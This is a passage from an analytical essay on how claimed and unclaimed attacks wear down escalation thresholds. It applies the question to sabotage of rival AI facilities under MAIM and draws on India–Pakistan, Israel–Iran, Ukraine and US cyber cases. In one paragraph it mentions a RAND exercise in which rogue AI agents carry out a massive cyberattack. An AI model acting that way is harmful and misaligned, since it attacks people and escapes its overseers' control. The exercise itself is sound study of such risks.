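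Delaney gives the most explicit odds: a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that it will then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or force, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of the outcome that MAIM predicts, and about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The second outcome would not necessarily mean war, since the United States might simply continue development in better-protected buildings. Delaney's estimates also cover everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, so they cannot be used to work out how the odds would change if China acknowledged an attack.

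### When silence is more alarming than a claim

An unclaimed attack might be more dangerous than an acknowledged one if the victim takes it for the start of a war. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times, with different players as senior American officials facing a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on the exercise, found that proper attribution was a key need in shaping the international response. The attackers in the scenario were rogue AI agents, a possibility that older theories of covert action did not have to consider. If an AI system might have done the damage by itself, an innocent rival and a guilty one would both deny involvement, and the victim could learn little from either denial.

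Whether an unclaimed attack is more alarming than a claimed one depends on what each side expects attackers to do. Suppose American officials initially see a 20 per cent chance that an attack on an AI facility is the start of a wider war. The table shows how that estimate changes under different expectations.

| Expectation | Chance that a limited attacker claims | Chance that an attacker starting a war claims | Fear of wider war after a claim | Fear of wider war after silence |
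|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attackers explain themselves | 70% | 20% | 7% | 40% |
| Limited attackers keep quiet | 20% | 70% | 47% | 9% |
| Both behave alike | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

Carson's theory belongs in the second row, since it treats secrecy, such as Moscow's about its pilots in Korea, as a sign of restraint. MAIM's supporters would presumably prefer something closer to the first row, in which a state that attacks an AI project says it has no further aims. Either convention could keep a conflict limited if both governments shared it. The worst result would come if the attacker kept quiet to show restraint while the victim expected a restrained attacker to state its aims.

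The first convention is also open to abuse, because a government about to start a war would benefit from claiming that its first strike was limited. The victim might then hesitate for a few hours. Lying would become more useful as more people believed such claims. A government could easily mislead through silence too, but a war's first large attack is hard to keep quiet for long.

With missiles, a claim could also come too late. Delaney notes that China's long-range DF-41 and DF-5B missiles seem unable to deliver a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. American commanders would see the launch and would have to consider nuclear war in the perhaps half an hour before impact. If they ordered a response in that time, a later statement that the target was only a data centre could not undo it. Beijing would have to warn Washington beforehand, as Washington warned Russia before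 Shayrat, or make its claim while the missile was in the air, when Washington would have good reason to doubt it.

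## How repeated use wears a threshold down

If China fired a missile at an American data centre and acknowledged it, leaders in both countries would judge the danger partly by what had followed earlier acknowledged strikes. A threshold is a shared expectation about what happens when it is crossed, so every crossing is evidence about what will follow the next one. Threshold erosion occurs when earlier crossings lead both sides to expect less escalation after the next.

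The line between conventional and nuclear weapons has instead grown stronger. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) took President Johnson's reference to nineteen years without nuclear use to imply that the nuclear states had built up an investment in restraint. Schelling recalled that by the 1980s there was no public discussion of whether the Soviet Union might use nuclear weapons in Afghanistan. He also asked whether the tradition could have recovered from a breach. If Nixon had used nuclear weapons in Vietnam in 1969 or 1970, would Israel have refrained from using them against Egypt in 1973? He thought nobody could know. Their use in Vietnam might have revived the horror of Hiroshima even more strongly, or it might have made the weapons seem useful, especially against an enemy that had none.

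When governments have avoided crossing a line for decades, people think they are unlikely to cross it, but have learned very little about what would happen if one did. Governments have crossed the acknowledgement threshold many times by claiming attacks, so there is a record of what happened afterwards, and much of it is reassuring.

### Counting the strikes that led to nothing

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how that record might change people's expectations. Suppose observers initially think a claimed strike on a rival has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a wider war, and hold this belief about as firmly as if they had seen five such strikes, four of which led to war. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(4, 1), and its average is 4/(4 + 1). Each further strike adds 1 to the first number if it leads to a wider war and 1 to the second if it does not.

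| What observers then see | Belief | Expected chance that the next claimed strike brings a wider war |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Beta(4, 1) | 80% |
| Three claimed strikes, no wider war | Beta(4, 4) | 50% |
| Six claimed strikes, no wider war | Beta(4, 7) | 36% |
| Three claimed strikes inside existing wars, each counting for half | Beta(4, 2.5) | 62% |
| Six claimed strikes without a wider war, then one that brings it | Beta(5, 7) | 42% |

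A firmly held belief weakens much more slowly. If observers' original 80 per cent estimate had been as firm as one based on fifty strikes, six quiet outcomes would lower it only to 71 per cent. An old, familiar threshold can therefore survive a few crossings better than a new one.

Attackers mostly claim responsibility for the strikes they judge safe. Suppose half of all possible strikes have a 10 per cent chance of bringing a wider war and the other half have a 90 per cent chance. Governments can tell which is which four times out of five, and they carry out only the strikes that look safe. Then 26 per cent of the strikes they carry out will lead to a wider war, but 74 per cent of the strikes they rejected would have done so. A leader who treats the record of past strikes as a guide to all strikes may be tempted to try one that earlier leaders rightly turned down.

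Connable, Campbell and Madden (2016) give an example of false reassurance in the RAND report *Stretching and Exploiting Thresholds for High-Order War*. Israel and Egypt fought a limited War of Attrition in the late 1960s and early 1970s, which Israeli leaders believed had established a tacit threshold for full-scale war. Egypt's attack in 1973 surprised them.

### Other ways to lose a line

Small steps can also wear down a threshold if each seems too minor to answer. The child in Schelling's story who edged into the water was using what strategists call salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines them as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence without provoking major retaliation. In a fait accompli, a state changes the situation without its rival's consent and leaves the rival to accept the change or try to reverse it.

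In the article's model, the rival gives in if it would lose more by retaliating than the present and future influence it could save. Suppose it would lose 10 by retaliating and loses 3 with each slice. A rival that considers one slice at a time never retaliates. But if it expects five slices, it could save 15 by stopping the first, so it retaliates at once. The attacker therefore wants each slice to look like the final one. It may say that its aims are limited, or that a patrol crossed the border by mistake.

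*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes crises as a game of "finding ways to advance without attacking". States look for grey areas in an opponent's red line and take what they can without openly firing on the other side. Two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 were in geographical grey areas, such as islands between two countries or unclear stretches of border.

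An official claim of responsibility is hard to divide into small steps, but a government can work up to one through hints and anonymous briefings. Once it has claimed a small raid, it can claim a larger one next time. The victim's promise to answer open attacks will then start to look "porous and infirm", as Schelling put it (quoted in War on the Rocks). But *Salami Tactics* warns that frequent and brazen steps make an attacker's aims look unlimited. Repetition can therefore alarm a victim as well as reassure it, and the victim's reaction probably depends largely on whether it sees the incidents as parts of one campaign.

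A government that claims an attack also gives a reason for it, which other governments can copy. Schelling gives the example of John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who wanted to get rid of the nuclear taboo. When Dulles discussed using atomic bombs to help the French at Dien Bien Phu, he may have hoped partly to set a precedent that would make their use internationally acceptable. A government may break a rule where little is at stake so that the rule does not restrict it later.

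Finally, a new threshold may replace the old one. Connable and colleagues distinguish exploiting a threshold, which means taking advantage of an opponent that cannot enforce it, from stretching it, which means forcing it to move or change. A successful stretch leaves a limit that may be as firm as the old one but allows more violence.

### What might restore it

Severe punishment can restore a line by making people afraid to cross it. In the Beta example, one wider war after six quiet strikes raises the estimate only from 36 to 42 per cent, though real leaders would probably learn more from a disaster than this calculation implies. But restoring the line this way requires a war that the line was supposed to prevent.

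A return to silence may work if people forget. Suppose old strikes count for half as much after ten years without a new one. The six quiet strikes then count as three, and the estimate rises from 36 per cent back to 50.

Explicit agreement is quicker because two governments can write down the limit. Schelling thought tacit conventions were sometimes harder to destroy than explicit ones, because they exist in people's minds rather than on "destructible paper". For the same reason, signing an agreement may not be enough to restore a tacit convention that has been lost.

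### India and Pakistan, 2016 to 2025

In September 2016 militants killed 18 Indian soldiers in Kashmir. DW's *India, Pakistan heat up over Kashmir* (2016) reports that eleven days later the Indian army announced "surgical strikes" on militants across the Line of Control, the de facto border. Pakistan said there had been no such raid, only cross-border fire that killed two of its soldiers. Stimson Center's *Three Years After Balakot* adds that India said it planned no further operations, and that Pakistan's denial meant it did not need to respond militarily.

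That October, India's foreign secretary told a parliamentary committee that the army had carried out limited operations across the line before, but that this was the first time the government had made one public.

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police. Indian aircraft then bombed what India called a terrorist camp at Balakot, in the first Indian airstrike on Pakistani soil since 1971. Pakistan's military spokesman revealed the intrusion before India officially claimed it. The next day Pakistani aircraft struck in Indian-administered Kashmir, and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, whom it soon released. India had called its attack a "non-military preemptive action", and Pakistan copied part of that justification, saying that it too had chosen "non-military targets".

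*Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary for the Stimson Center, reconstructs the May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan, which followed the killing of 26 tourists in Kashmir. India struck nine sites on 7 May, two of them in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, and called the attack "focused, measured, and non-escalatory". Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. Both sides then used drones, and on the last night India struck at least eleven sites, including an airbase near Islamabad, while Pakistan fired ballistic missiles.

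| | 2016 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Just across the Line of Control | Undisputed Pakistani territory | Pakistani Punjab and an airbase near the capital |
| India's main weapons | Special forces | Crewed aircraft | Cruise missiles, drones, artillery |
| Pakistan's response | Denied the raid | Airstrike the next day | Air defence, then drones and ballistic missiles |
| Deaths | Two soldiers, according to Pakistan; more, according to India | None at Balakot, according to Pakistan; many, according to India | Apparently fewer than 200 on both sides |

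India learned from the claimed strikes that it could strike harder, and Pakistan learned that it should hit back harder. An observer using the Beta model might miss this and record only three claimed strikes and no general war. After 2019, India's air force chief said Balakot had shown that India could use air power and still control escalation. Khalid Kidwai, a retired Pakistani general, said Pakistan's policy was to answer a limited attack with "Quid Pro Quo Plus", and credited nuclear weapons with deterring India from doing more.

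Near misses are also recorded as successes. When Clary wrote, there was minimal evidence for a rumour that India had hit an alleged nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills. In August 2026, General Anil Chauhan, India's defence chief during the crisis, said an Indian munition searching for radars might have hit the site by accident, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). In a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld, Clary warned India and Pakistan against concluding that they could fight without going nuclear.

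India's public claims may not have caused this escalation, since its wish to punish Pakistan is older than the claims. South Asian Voices (2025), an online magazine, traces 25 years of attempts to find a military answer to terrorism, starting with a large mobilisation in 2001. A strike meant to punish an enemy and satisfy voters has to be public, so in that sense the claims followed from the policy.

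Yet each claim seems to have made it harder for the Indian government to do less the next time. Before the 2025 crisis, a Stimson Center commentary asked whether the "memory and myth of Balakot" would make escalation more appealing. By April 2025, according to Clary, people were debating only the form and scale of India's response.

There is less evidence that the claims provoked Pakistan. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, stressed the location of the attack when he told Reuters that hitting the airbase near the capital had left Pakistan "with no option but to retaliate". Pakistan's public denial of its first drone attacks also caused trouble, because when India struck back on 8 May, Pakistanis saw further Indian aggression instead of a response. Some members of the Pakistani elite complained that their government should already have retaliated.

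Two days after the ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi described something close to a new threshold to replace the old one. PMIndia's *PM addresses the nation*, the official summary of his speech, says that India will answer any terrorist attack, will not give in to nuclear threats, and will no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that shelter them. Modi called this a "new normal" and said India had only suspended its operations. Under this policy, an openly claimed strike is the expected response to a terrorist attack, so any remaining limit must lie at a higher level of escalation. One possible limit is the use of crewed aircraft in the other side's airspace, which neither side appears to have tried in 2025. But Clary attributes this to fear of air defences, so it may not be a limit that either side accepts.

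India and Pakistan have also tried to restore restraint through agreements. After more than 5,000 reported ceasefire violations in 2020, they agreed to a new ceasefire in Kashmir in February 2021. It held for about four years and collapsed after the strikes of May 2025. Older agreements have lasted longer. In September 2026, after a Pakistani warship collided with an Indian one, India protested under a 1991 agreement that also requires notice of major exercises, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026). Every January since 1992, the two governments have exchanged lists of nuclear sites that another agreement bars them from attacking. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), a report from a British think tank, includes such confidence-building measures among the mechanisms that have helped end crises between the two countries. None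 of these agreements restored the old reluctance to announce a strike, but they kept other limits in place.

### Israel and Iran, from silence to war

For more than a decade, Israel was widely believed to be killing Iranian scientists and sabotaging nuclear sites, but it rarely admitted it. The Damascus strike of April 2024 began an exchange of attacks that month, and open war came only fourteen months after the strike. On 1 October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel after Israel killed Hezbollah's leader. On 26 October Israel bombed air defences and missile factories in Iran, and for the first time its army announced an attack on Iranian territory as it happened. Iran played down the damage and did not strike back.

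On 13 June 2025, Israel began a twelve-day war with a large attack that it acknowledged immediately. American bombers joined on 22 June, and President Trump announced their strikes the same evening. Iran gave warning before it retaliated with a missile attack on an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed. Eight months later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

This sequence fits the erosion account, because Iran had absorbed a claimed strike in October 2024 before Israel tried a much bigger one. But the balance of power had also changed. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and its October strike had damaged Iran's air defences. Both would have made an attack in June 2025 more attractive to Israel even if no one's beliefs about claims had changed.

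Israel's acknowledgment of its attacks in June 2025 almost certainly followed from its decision to escalate, since no government could have denied a twelve-day bombing campaign. Its acknowledgment of the October 2024 attack is more likely to have affected later escalation, because Israel could have tried to stay silent, as it had after Isfahan. Acknowledging the attack gave Iran a reason to retaliate, and when Iran did not, Israel learned that an acknowledged attack would not always provoke retaliation.

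The twelve-day war is also discouraging evidence about whether attackers will be severely punished. It did great damage to Iran, which had not started it. The attackers may have learned that they could withstand another war.

### Ukraine's strikes inside Russia

Ukraine gradually moved from silence to openly claiming attacks. In April 2022, after helicopters attacked a fuel depot in the Russian city of Belgorod, Ukraine's government would not take responsibility. That August, explosions wrecked aircraft at a Russian base in occupied Crimea, and Ukraine's top general did not acknowledge a missile attack until September. In July 2023, after drones had hit Moscow, President Zelensky said that the war was returning to Russia's territory.

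When Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, Ukraine's government said very little for several days. Zelensky then acknowledged the operation, and later that month he said the idea of Russian red lines had crumbled. Leaders rarely come this close to announcing an update like the one in the Beta model. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to attack bombers at several airbases, and Zelensky publicly praised the operation the same day. Russia described a large barrage five days later as a response, but it had fired similar barrages in the weeks before the attack.

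Ukraine's claims of responsibility seem to have resulted from escalation more than they caused it. Ukraine first stayed silent partly for the sake of Western governments, which worried about a wider war and had restricted the use of their weapons inside Russia. As Ukraine built more of its own drones and those governments relaxed their restrictions, it had less reason to stay silent. Zelensky's conclusion about red lines is open to the objection about selection, because Ukraine had tried smaller attacks first and watched how Russia reacted. Russia was also already using most of its conventional forces against Ukraine, which left less room for a wider war than there would be between two countries at peace.

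### American statements about cyber operations

American officials have talked more openly about cyber operations in 2026 but have revealed little about the effects. After American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, Trump said the lights of Caracas had largely gone off because of "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command and Space Command had helped clear a path for the aircraft. Neither said outright that hackers had cut the power. In early March, Caine said the same two commands had been among the first to act in the war with Iran, disrupting Iran's ability to see and communicate.

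Both statements accompanied open military attacks, so admitting to hacking cannot have driven the escalation. The statements may have made it more normal for officials to mention cyber operations, but a government takes very little extra risk by admitting that it hacked an enemy it is also bombing.

A better test is Trump's confirmation in 2020 that the United States had carried out a cyberattack in 2018 on a Russian company known for spreading propaganda online. The two countries were at peace, and Russia did not retaliate openly. However, the attack had only interrupted the company's internet access, and the confirmation came almost two years after it. Neither this case nor those of 2026 is much evidence of what would happen if a government promptly acknowledged a cyberattack that had destroyed a rival's data centre.

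### What carries over to AI facilities

The wartime strikes of 2026 can count as precedents for rivals at peace only if observers think the situations are similar. Suppose an observer starts with the Beta(4, 1) belief and then sees a dozen claimed attacks on data centres, none of which widened a war. If the observer gives each attack full weight, the expected chance of a wider war after the next claimed strike falls from 80 to 24 per cent. If each gets a tenth of that weight, the chance falls only to 65 per cent, and if each gets none, it stays at 80. Observers cannot tell from the strikes which weight is right, and officials in Washington and Beijing may choose different ones.

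A low weight seems more reasonable, because the attackers and victims of 2026 were already at war. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025), in a study for the American military, report some indication that crises are most volatile in their early stages, when the two sides have yet to learn each other's red lines. Russia and Ukraine had years to learn each other's red lines before they attacked data centres, but the United States and China would have no such experience.

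The military reasons Russia and Iran gave in 2026 may be easier to reuse, because a government could apply them to almost any large cloud company with military customers, including those that run advanced AI. MAIM would need a justification based on what a rival's AI might become, so the first government to acknowledge an attack and justify it that way would set a new precedent.

The United States and China could help protect the threshold in advance by agreeing not to attack certain AI facilities and exchanging lists of them, as India and Pakistan do with nuclear sites. Large data centres are hard to hide, so the lists would reveal less than they might seem to. But governments that want to keep the option of sabotage, as MAIM's supporters do, would have little reason to sign.

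A long campaign of unclaimed sabotage could weaken the threshold before anyone claims an attack. Thirteen two-week delays set a developer back the same six months as one missile strike. If the developer's government tolerated all thirteen, an attacker might conclude that it would also tolerate a fourteenth that the attacker hinted at causing, and then one that the attacker openly claimed. The victim might also conclude that it had already survived the worst. This salami problem is most serious if the victim knows about the sabotage and tolerates it.

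Repeated unacknowledged attacks could also strengthen the threshold. If two rivals sabotage each other for ten years and neither ever admits it, they may come to treat silence as a rule, much as decades without nuclear use strengthened the nuclear threshold. The first government to claim an attack would then break that rule, and the victim might respond to all ten years of suspected sabotage as well as the claimed attack.
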